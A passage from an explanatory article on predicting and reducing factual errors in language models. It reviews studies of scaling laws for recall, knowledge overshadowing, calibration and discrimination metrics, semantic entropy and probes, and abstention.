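The formula explains 60% of the variance in the 384 scores (an R² of 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Individual forecasts can still be far off. Among the highest third of predictions, the typical error is about 0.20, so a forecast of 0.81 is compatible with a true score of 0.6. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are the same size, and the formula predicts an average score of 0.17 for both across the 24 topics, but they scored 0.32 and 0.05. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61, while its later Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45. Fits within a single model family explain more of the variance, with an R² between 0.74 and 0.94, but each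 is based on only three to six models.

Noisy scoring doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the R² was again 0.60 when the researchers scored only whether the title belonged to a real paper. They suggest that differences in training are responsible, which a formula containing only size and topic can't capture.

### Models outside the fit

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the largest model used to fit the formula. The formula predicts a score of 0.91 on climate change and 0.56 on preventing rural school dropout, and the model scored 0.90 and 0.43. The predicted average over all 24 topics is 0.82, which is close to the actual 0.85 despite the extrapolation.

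The pattern across topics is less convincing. The formula predicts that this model's quality should rise steadily from 0.56 on the rarest topic to 0.94 on the most common, but the correlation between its quality and topic frequency was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. They may be right, but for this model the formula still predicted the average well and was little use for telling most topics apart.

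Testing the formula on DeepSeek V4 Pro also makes it look more accurate than it generally is. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, in this case 49 billion. The study includes 12 such models, none of which were used to fit the formula. The table compares several of them with the formula's average over the 24 topics, where P is the total number of parameters.

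| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Forecast quality | Observed quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The forecast is too high by more than 0.05 for eight of the 12 models, and by 0.36 for GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models tend to fall below the curve. A developer who used this formula to plan a model like GPT-OSS would have expected mediocre recall and got recall close to the minimum. The formula can't be used for closed models such as GPT-5, because their developers don't publish their sizes.

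Smith and colleagues also note that they studied only one kind of fact, in English, with one prompt, and that they only observed existing models. Because larger models tend to have better training data, they can't show that topic frequency causes better recall. That would require training models that differ only in how much text about a topic their training data contains.

### Knowing more and guessing less

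A larger study of short questions supports the general trend. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions were about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a museum was founded. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points of accuracy, and size alone explained 91% of the variance. The 91% isn't directly comparable with the 60% above, because Li used each model's average over all the questions, and averaging removes much of the noise. When Smith and colleagues compared only their models' averages with size, size explained 79% of the variance.

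Part of Li's close fit comes from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them by which of six reference models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This favours questions on which size helps. However, Li also compared size with published scores on SimpleQA, which was not designed this way, and found an R² of 0.90 across ten models.

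Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models showed no more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. A scaling law fitted to last year's models should therefore still work for this year's. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-analysed an earlier version of the work and found that this result held up in every variation they tried.

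The law has not reliably estimated the size of closed models from their accuracy. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC corrected an undisclosed scoring rule, removed ambiguous questions, and got 1.5 trillion. Li conceded the point, and the revised version gives a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The law is more useful for predicting accuracy from size, because accuracy changes so slowly with size that a threefold uncertainty about size corresponds to only about eight points of accuracy.

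Li also found a reason why topic counts are only rough predictors. Accuracy seems to depend on how often the training text states the particular fact, which is only loosely related to fame. Thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, but few of them say when it opened. For the best-known entities, models got names right 73% of the time and founding years 47%. For obscure ones, the rates were nearly equal, at 30% and 26%. A formula that uses one number for a whole topic will miss such differences.

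All of these laws describe how much a model recalls, but they don't determine how often it is wrong, because a model that doesn't know an answer can either guess or abstain. On Li's three most obscure tiers, GPT-4.1 and its mini version guessed wrong on 98% to 99% of the questions they did not answer correctly. This guess rate was 3% to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5 and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. If a scaling law correctly forecasts 70% accuracy for a new model, the model's overall error rate will be 29.4% with a guess rate of 98%, but 1.2% with a guess rate of 4%. This difference of a factor of about 25 comes from the developer's choices after pretraining, which the scaling law does not account for.

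*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports the same split in the first version of Artificial Analysis's benchmark. Accuracy rose clearly with size among open models, but larger models did not consistently have lower guess rates. On an index that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 beat some models of similar or larger size.

Abstention also distorts the scaling laws for recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 72.6% on Li's questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, got only 51.1%. This gap probably overstates the difference in what the models know, because Li's scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. On one of the obscure tiers, the newer model declined 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model.

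### When more data means more errors

Outsiders can't tell whether a commercial model's wrong answer concerns a fact that was missing from its training data or one that it was trained on but didn't retain. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) removed that uncertainty in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* by training their own models at Google DeepMind. The models were small even for the time, with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, so the exact error rates are mainly of historical interest. But studies of commercial models can't isolate the effects that the paper measured.

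The training data came from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, relation and object, such as an album, the relation "track" and a song title. The researchers turned each fact into a short string and trained models on 1% of the graph (about 6.5 million facts), 10% or all of it. They tested each model by giving it a subject and a relation and having it supply the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if the training data did not list that object for the subject and relation.

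For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training reduced errors. Reaching a low error rate took 20 or more passes through the data, when developers normally made one or a few. It also took models about ten times larger than the standard advice of the time recommended for that amount of text. After the longest training on the 1% sample, even the largest model was wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had been trained on repeatedly. On facts held back from training, no model's error rate fell below 50%.

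With the same model and the same number of passes, error rates were higher for the 10% sample than for the 1% sample. More text usually lowers error rates, but more data from the graph raised them because each fact appears in it only once, so ten times as much data means ten times as many facts to memorise. A model with room for 6 million facts, for example, could hold most of the 1% sample but less than a tenth of the 65 million facts in the 10% sample. Ordinary text repeats popular facts in many different wordings, so more text also gives a model more practice on the same facts. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why more data normally helps. If they are right, a developer who adds a large database of one-off facts to the training text may raise the model's error rate on those facts, even when every entry is true.

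After about 20 passes through the training data, the models' answers about unseen facts began to get worse, as the models memorised the data instead of learning general patterns.

In the same study, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the best model's error rate from about 5% to about 1.5% on facts it had seen, with no further training. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 1, the model picks each word with the probability it has assigned to it, and at 0 it always picks the most probable word.

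Lowering the temperature also reduced recall, which the researchers measured by asking each question 16 times and counting how many of the correct answers appeared at least once. If a model is asked to name one author of a ten-author paper, at temperature 0 it gives the same name all 16 times, so its recall is at most 10%. At temperature 1 it may name most of the ten, but also occasionally someone who had nothing to do with the paper. This limit on recall doesn't apply to questions with only one right answer. Temperature therefore gives an operator some influence over the error rate, but the operator can't know which setting will meet a chosen target.

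Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to spot the remaining errors, and found that the errors of larger models were harder to detect. But their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common errors are, although they say it does not. A detector that flags answers at random scores about 0.50 when half the answers are wrong and about 0.05 when 5% are. Larger models made fewer errors, so their detectors' scores would have tended to fall even if each error had been just as easy to spot.

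### Popular facts that displace rare ones

Some errors come from a model mixing up two things it has learned. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un". The model linked "North Korea" so strongly to the country's leader that the word "singer" had no effect.

To measure this, they trained models on artificial pairs of statements that share most of their words. In their illustration, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". If the first statement is 100 times as common, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The researchers define a relative hallucination rate:

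R = HR / RR

HR is how often the model gives the popular answer to the rare prompt, where that answer is wrong. RR is how often the model gives the popular answer to the popular prompt, where that answer is right.

When three quantities were varied one at a time, the error rate R rose linearly with the logarithm of each. The first was how many times more common the popular statement was than the less popular one, from 2 to 100. The second was the length of the whole prompt relative to the distinguishing words, so a single important word is easier to lose in a long question. The third was model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, with larger models more prone to this kind of error.

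They then used the lines fitted to artificial data to forecast R for existing models that they fine-tuned on invented facts, written in ordinary English, about subjects such as places and the order of events. The forecasts were off by 8.0% of the true value on average. Few other researchers have forecast a hallucination rate before training and then checked the forecast.

The conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers had written the fine-tuning data themselves and knew exactly how often each statement appeared. They say that measuring popularity in real text remains an open problem, and without that measurement the formula can't be applied to a commercial model. The lines also can't continue forever, because a logarithm grows without limit but the model can't give the popular answer more than 100% of the time.

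The law and the finding that larger models recall more can both be true of the same models, though they seem to conflict. For example, a small model might give the popular answer to 60% of popular prompts and 30% of rare ones, so that R is 0.5. A larger model might give it to 95% of popular prompts and 57% of rare ones, so that R is 0.6. If users send 100 popular prompts for every rare one, and the models make no other errors on the rare ones, the overall error rate falls from about 40% to 5.5%, even though users with the rare question are nearly twice as likely to get a wrong answer.

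Zhang and colleagues also built a remedy for overshadowing, called CoDA. It hides one part of the question at a time to find words that the model is ignoring, then lowers the probability of answers that are just as likely without those words. On their own test of overshadowing, CoDA raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. The model still got about half the questions wrong, and the method provides no way to set the error rate in advance.

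### Errors when the facts are in front of the model

A model can also misstate facts that the user has just supplied. In data-to-text generation, a program receives a table or a list of facts and writes sentences from it. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, studied how often the sentences departed from the data. Inconsistency generally fell quickly as models grew to about 3 or 4 billion parameters and then levelled off, so the scaling in the title is a decrease.

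They fine-tuned 19 models from the Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, and scored the output with four automatic measures of consistency. In most cases, an exponential curve fitted better than a power law:

F(x) = C·e^(βx) + D

Here x is the size of the model, and the fitted values of β were mostly between −1.8 and −0.6. If x is in billions of parameters and β is −1, each additional billion removes 63% of the remaining inconsistency above the constant D. At 4 billion, less than 2% of C is left, but D remains however large the model becomes. Under a power law, the number of parameters has to be multiplied by the same factor for each equal proportional improvement, so progress is slower but continues for longer.

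The early levelling-off makes sense if the task needs little stored knowledge. A model that describes a restaurant's price range from a table only has to copy it faithfully, which a fairly small model can learn to do. The evidence for the exact shape of the curve is weaker. Each curve has three adjustable constants but was fitted to only five to eight models, and in the five-model BLOOM family both kinds of curve often failed a basic test of fit. No human checked the automatic scores.

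Inconsistency did rise with model size in some cases on two datasets about narrow subjects, restaurants and video games, but only when the models picked the most probable word at each step or searched for the most probable sentence. When the models chose words partly by chance, inconsistency fell with size as usual. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that the most probable wording may repeat errors in the training data, or that large models learn the quirks of a narrow dataset too closely, but they did not test either explanation. Even an ordinary setting such as the method of choosing words can reverse the trend, which complicates prediction.

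### Why size helps with some errors and not others

A larger model can store more facts, so it makes fewer errors about facts that were in the training data but didn't fit in a smaller model. Increasing size helps less when a user asks about something that doesn't exist, because there is no fact to store.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) shows that large models handle some impossible programming requests much better than others. When asked for code to do something theoretically impossible, models with up to 7 billion parameters made up an answer 84% of the time, and those with at least 80 billion did so 32% of the time. But when the request mentioned a plausible-sounding package that didn't exist in the public JavaScript or Rust registries, even the largest models went along with it 85% of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, had identical overall rates of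 46%. Models probably do worse on nonexistent packages because they can sometimes work out that a task is impossible, but can only recognize that a package doesn't exist if they know the registry well enough.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), failures to recognise what a question is about fell from 54.75% among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% among larger commercial models, while errors of detail fell by only about 25%. About 40% of the stronger models' responses still contained exactly one false fact, which is harder for a reader to catch than a response about the wrong person. This fits the Smith study, where some models cite real papers but get the year or a co-author wrong.

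The choice of measure can even reverse the apparent effect of model size. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined how accuracy changes over a long response. Larger models made fewer errors at the start, but their accuracy deteriorated faster by the paper's measure, which divides the rise in error rate per claim by the initial error rate. Suppose a small model's error rate starts at 20% and rises 2 percentage points with each claim, while a large model's starts at 5% and rises 1 point. The ratio is 0.1 for the small model and 0.2 for the large one, so the large model looks twice as bad, although it makes fewer errors throughout the response.

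The decline in accuracy within a response is still a problem for forecasting, whichever model is better. It appeared at every size the study tested, so a developer who applies the error rate from one-sentence answers to page-long biographies will underestimate the number of errors.

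## Anticipating which answers will be wrong

A scaling law might correctly forecast that a new model will get 80% of medical questions right. A nurse couldn't use that forecast to decide which answers to check, even if most of the errors were about recently approved drugs.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Picking out doubtful answers requires a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that an answer is right. The score may come from the model itself or from a separate program. Researchers test the scores by checking how well they predict which answers are right.

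A calibrated model that states 70% confidence on 200 answers should get about 140 of them right. To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |a_b − c_b|

N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, a_b is the share of that group that is right, and c_b is the group's average confidence.

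Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

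The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence c_i in an answer and the result y_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Suppose two models, Flat and Split, each answer 4,000 questions and get 3,200 right. Flat assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Split assigns 95% to 3,000 answers, of which 2,850 are right, and 35% to the other 1,000, of which 350 are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated. Flat's scores are all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. For Split, 89% of the right answers and 19% of the wrong ones are in the high-confidence group. A right answer outranks a wrong one 72% of the time and ties with it 26% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

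A user who discards Split's 1,000 low-confidence answers keeps 3,000, of which 150 are wrong. This lowers the error rate from 20% to 5%, but it also discards 350 right answers. A user of Flat has no reason to discard one answer rather than another, and discarding a quarter of them at random leaves the error rate at 20%.

We can add a third model, Inflated, which gives the same answers as Split but states 100% where Split states 95%, and 90% where Split states 35%.

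| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Split | 95% or 35% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Inflated | 100% or 90% | 0.175 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Inflated has the worst Brier score, but it is more useful than Flat to anyone who has tested it and knows that "90%" means 35%. The reason becomes clear if we split the Brier score into three parts:

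Brier = Σ_b (n_b / N)(c_b − a_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / N)(a_b − a)² + a(1 − a)

Here a is the model's overall accuracy, and every answer in a group has the same stated confidence. The first term penalizes poor calibration, the second rewards sorting answers into groups with different accuracy, and the third depends only on overall accuracy. For Split the sum is 0 − 0.0675 + 0.16, or 0.0925. Inflated has the same second and third terms, but its calibration penalty is 0.0775.

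Because of the third part, a model can also improve its Brier score just by making fewer errors. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.05, much better than Split, although its confidence does not help identify which of its answers are wrong. The measure of unpredictability in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* has the same property, since it is the lowest Brier score that any predictor can reach within its budget.

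The AUROC doesn't determine how useful a score is either. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the scores of its right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.85, discarding the lowest-scoring quarter of answers reduces the error rate to about 9%, compared with 5% for Split. With an AUROC of 0.75, the error rate falls only to about 13%.

### Asking the model how sure it is

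A confidence score can be obtained in several ways. A user can ask the model for one, or ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Someone with access to the model's internal workings can look for signs of error there. A separate program can also predict from the question whether the model will get it right.

The easiest way to anticipate a wrong answer is to ask the model how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues tried this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents, meaning they used tools and took several steps to finish a task. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where an agent might change a booking or issue a refund. After each task, the researchers asked the model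 to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100 and reminded it to consider any errors it had met.

Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On GAIA, a recent model's average confidence is therefore a better guide to its overall success rate than an older model's, but its confidence in a particular task isn't reliably a better guide to whether it succeeded at that task.

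Greater accuracy could produce this pattern even if a model's confidence became no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model always states 95% confidence and is right half the time, its calibration error is 0.45. If its successor also always states 95% but is right 90% of the time, the error falls to 0.05, while the AUROC stays at 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score, their overall score for predictability, is not. A rise in that score should therefore be read alongside the AUROC.

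Benchmark errors can also make a model look overconfident, because a model that solves a task and says so is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Other researchers had found faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26 for their main results. Calibration was one of the measures that improved most on the clean set. But 26 tasks are very few for measuring discrimination. If an agent completes 20 of them, the AUROC depends on how confident it was on the six it failed, and running each task five times doesn't add new kinds of failure.

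The results also cover failed tasks in general, including wrong actions as well as false claims. Because the question came at the end, a low rating could prompt someone to check a refund but couldn't stop the agent from issuing it.

Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because they consider it the only one available to people who use leading models through ordinary interfaces. That is an overstatement, because these users can usually also ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

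### Errors that repeat

The idea behind repeated questions is that a model that knows a fact will give it every time, while a model that is guessing will give different answers. Semantic entropy turns this into a number. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and calculates

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all agree, H is 0. If they split five and five between two cities, H is 0.69. A higher value suggests a greater risk of error.

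Checking whether repeated answers disagree fails to catch errors when a model is consistently wrong. If a model gives a certain wrong answer half the time, the chance that ten attempts all produce it is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so disagreement will almost always expose the problem. If it gives that answer 95% of the time, all ten attempts produce it in about 60% of cases, and at 99% this rises to about 90%. Asking more times gives a more precise estimate of how consistent the model is, but no new evidence about whether the answer is true.

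*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found many such errors in four small open models, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, tested on general trivia and two sets of medical and biological questions. A substantial share of Qwen3 4B's trivia answers had an entropy of almost exactly zero. These included both right answers and "confidently wrong" ones, so entropy could not be used to tell them apart.

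The researchers compared entropy with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity as the model processes a question. They trained each probe on questions whose answers they had already marked right or wrong. The probe gave different scores to many answers that all had zero entropy. Neither method was always better. On trivia, entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.88 against 0.81, while the probe was ahead for Qwen3 4B, 0.89 against 0.84. Both scored 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B.

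An entropy score can have a respectable AUROC even when many of the answers that look safest are wrong. Suppose 600 of a model's 1,000 answers have an entropy of zero, and 90 of those 600 are wrong. No entropy cut-off can separate the 600, so the error rate among the answers kept can't fall below 15%, however many of the other 400 a user discards. Similarly, no entropy-based score could bring Ministral 8B's error rate on the biomedical questions down to 15% unless the user discarded nearly all the answers.

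Scores that combined entropy with the probe did reach lower error rates on that test, and they generally improved both AUROC and the trade-off between errors and coverage elsewhere. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe didn't reliably help users meet a chosen error rate. Phillips and colleagues also note that they fitted the combination on the same examples as the probe, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. It is unclear whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for long answers. A probe also needs marked examples and access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to customers.

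Some consistent errors have a cause outside the model. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studies documents that give ordinary words a special meaning. In one distribution contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model given only the second clause will probably answer that the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list. The clause contains no sign that the word has a special meaning, so the model has no basis for being less confident. This often happens in systems that search long documents and give a model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, the search found the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

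For their main experiment, they wrote vocabularies for an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group and asked 761 multiple-choice questions without supplying the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 wrong. When they asked each of those questions ten more times, the model gave the same wrong answer every time on 93 of them (41%). A majority vote over the ten answers was still wrong on 62% of the 229.

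Invented words caused fewer errors than common words with new meanings. On a matched set of questions, the error rate was 25% for invented words, 44% for redefined words and 15% for words in their usual sense. Errors on redefined words were also the hardest to predict. Disagreement between answers predicted them with an AUROC of 0.56, and the model's stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

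The researchers designed these questions to provoke the failure, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Language models drafted the answer keys, and two other models checked a sample of 20 questions from each source. Both accepted the key for 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions but only 13 of those about real contracts, so the evidence on warning signs is strongest for the invented vocabularies.

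Providing the definition helped far more than any confidence score, raising DeepSeek's accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%. Asking the model to first explain the word from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 71%, because this corrected 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones. Definitions also seemed to make confidence more informative. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence, had an AUROC of 0.64 on contract questions without a definition and 0.87 with a short explanation drawn from the contract. Wu and Xiao point out that the explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the errors may simply have been easier to detect.

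Checking an answer with a different model is a limited safeguard because models often make the same errors. DeepSeek made 78% of the errors that OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra made on the questions they shared, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Models also share errors on ordinary factual questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so a hospital that accepted an answer because all five agreed would have accepted these errors. Similar training data might explain the overlap, though the study couldn't establish the cause.

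### Predicting from the question alone

Users can only partly predict from a question's difficulty whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models did better on questions that people found easier, but even large models with extensive further training weren't reliable at any level of difficulty. In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the study, Schellaert added that human checking wouldn't solve the problem, because people rely on models too much and fail to spot wrong answers.

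Those results are from models that are now several generations old. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later listed dozens of similar failures in newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they called the examples anecdotal, and a list can't show how common such failures are.

Later work by several of the same researchers suggests that the failures do follow a pattern, although a single difficulty score is too crude to capture it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026. Eleven scales concern abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text, and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Five concern knowledge of the natural sciences, the applied sciences, the formal sciences, the social sciences and humanities, and everyday life.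 The last two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, each further level should reduce the number of people who can answer a question to about a tenth. Roughly one person in 10 can answer at level 2, and one in 10,000 at level 5. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. One question in the collection, about a 58-year-old man, is rated 5 for applied sciences, which include medicine, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for working with numbers and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

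GPT-4o assigned the ratings, following written instructions with three example questions for each level. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 themselves and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

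To predict a particular model's errors, the researchers first ran it on the whole collection and recorded which answers were right. They then trained a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and averages their predictions. One tree might test whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3, then whether the demand for scientific knowledge is above 4, and so on until it reaches an estimated chance of success. The forest's inputs are the question's 18 ratings and its "unguessability", the chance that a random guess is wrong (75% for a question with four options). The forest receives neither the wording of the question nor the model's answer. Training takes about four seconds on a laptop processor, but rating each new question requires a separate request to GPT-4o for every scale.

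Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 models and compared the forests with two predictors that use the question's wording. One was another random forest, which used an average of numerical codes for the words. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model. The researchers tested every predictor in three ways. In the easiest test, the questions came from the same tasks as the training questions. In the other two, they came from whole tasks or whole benchmarks held back from training. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

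| Test questions | 18 scales and unguessability: AUROC (ECE) | Fine-tuned Llama: AUROC (ECE) | Word codes: AUROC (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.805 (0.032) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.740 (0.047) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings discriminated no better than the fine-tuned Llama but were much better calibrated. The ratings had a larger advantage on unfamiliar questions. A predictor that works from wording can learn that questions containing a certain phrase tend to be hard, but this doesn't help on a new benchmark that lacks the phrase. For GPT-4o, the word-code predictor's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.40, so it tended to give higher scores to the questions that GPT-4o got wrong. Flat, which predicts the model's average accuracy for every question, would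 have an AUROC of 0.5 on all three tests.

A predictor of a model's errors can stay well calibrated on new benchmarks while getting worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For OpenAI's o1, the predictor's AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, but its calibration error stayed between 0.01 and 0.02. Someone could still have used the predictor to estimate o1's score on a new set of questions, but would have had much more trouble identifying which questions o1 would get wrong. AUROC fell similarly for the other models trained to reason at length, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

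The researchers blame the decline on gaps in the collection. Some benchmarks combine demands in ways that no other benchmark does, and few questions are too hard for the best models. The researchers expect that a more varied collection would make performance on new benchmarks as good as on familiar ones, but they haven't shown this.

*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary for general readers, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on unfamiliar tasks. The preprint gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those models, but on familiar tasks. If the 88% comes from these AUROCs, it means that the method ranks a right answer above a wrong one about 88% of the time, not that 88% of its predictions are correct.

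In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the most important rating was how far a question requires someone to recognise what they do and don't know, followed by unguessability. A predictor using six of the 19 inputs did nearly as well as one using all of them, and slightly better for o1 on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.74. This suggests that the forest trained on all 19 had learned some patterns that didn't hold on those benchmarks. A predictor that used only unusualness, length and unguessability also did fairly well. Part of the method's success therefore comes from features of the test, such as multiple-choice options, that real users' questions seldom have.

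Factual errors call for further caution because the collection mixes olympiad mathematics, chemistry and law with simple questions about dates, so a predictor can get a good AUROC by telling hard subjects from easy ones. It is harder to predict which of two history questions a model will get wrong. When the researchers plotted success against the level of demand on each scale, the slope was steep for some abilities but shallowest for knowledge of social sciences and humanities, which includes history, literature and art. This fits Li's finding that accuracy seems to depend on how often the training text states a fact, a frequency the scales don't measure.

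Real questions are also messier than the ones tested. The researchers removed about 16% of their original questions because GPT-4o judged them to be ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, and later dropped about 12% of the remainder because two automatic graders didn't clearly agree. A predictor based on ratings can't predict errors that depend on wording, since two versions of a question normally get the same ratings even if the model answers only one correctly. It also couldn't detect the special meaning of "Trademarks" from the clause alone. Wu and Xiao tried something similar, using a small model's uncertainty about each question to predict the larger models' errors. On redefined common words, the AUROC was 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for the other. With the answer key, the same small model reached 0.85 on DeepSeek's errors across all the kinds of word. This makes it useful for choosing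 hard test questions, but not for warning a user who doesn't have the answer.

Even so, ratings on the general scales predicted errors better for larger Llama models than for smaller ones. On familiar tasks, the AUROC rose with size, from 0.79 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.87 for the one with 405 billion. This changes the interpretation of the 2024 study, because people's trouble in foreseeing larger models' errors must come at least partly from the cues they use. The supplement cites a forecasting exercise by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which people did only marginally better than chance at predicting what GPT-4 could do. It also cites evidence that longer explanations make users more confident in an answer whether or not it is right.

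## Controlling errors by choosing when to answer

A warning that an answer is probably wrong prevents an error only if a person or a program acts on it. The simplest action is to withhold the answer.

A developer can reduce errors by increasing what the model can get right or by changing what it says. A larger model, more training data, documents to search and tools such as a calculator all increase what it can get right. Abstaining, attaching warnings to doubtful claims and making fewer claims change only what it says. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, better training might turn 100 of those wrong answers into right ones. Abstention can only replace them with "I don't know", and in practice it also loses some right answers. Its advantage is that an operator can adjust it after training, whereas nobody can increase a model's knowledge by a chosen amount.

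Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and giving the model the passages found. It can correct errors about facts the model never stored, but it also creates new sources of error. The search can miss the right passage, as it did with most of the definitions in Wu and Xiao's contracts, and the model can misread what it receives. Even with web browsing on, about one in eight of o3's claims in OpenAI's chart was false, though that figure alone can't show how many errors browsing removed.

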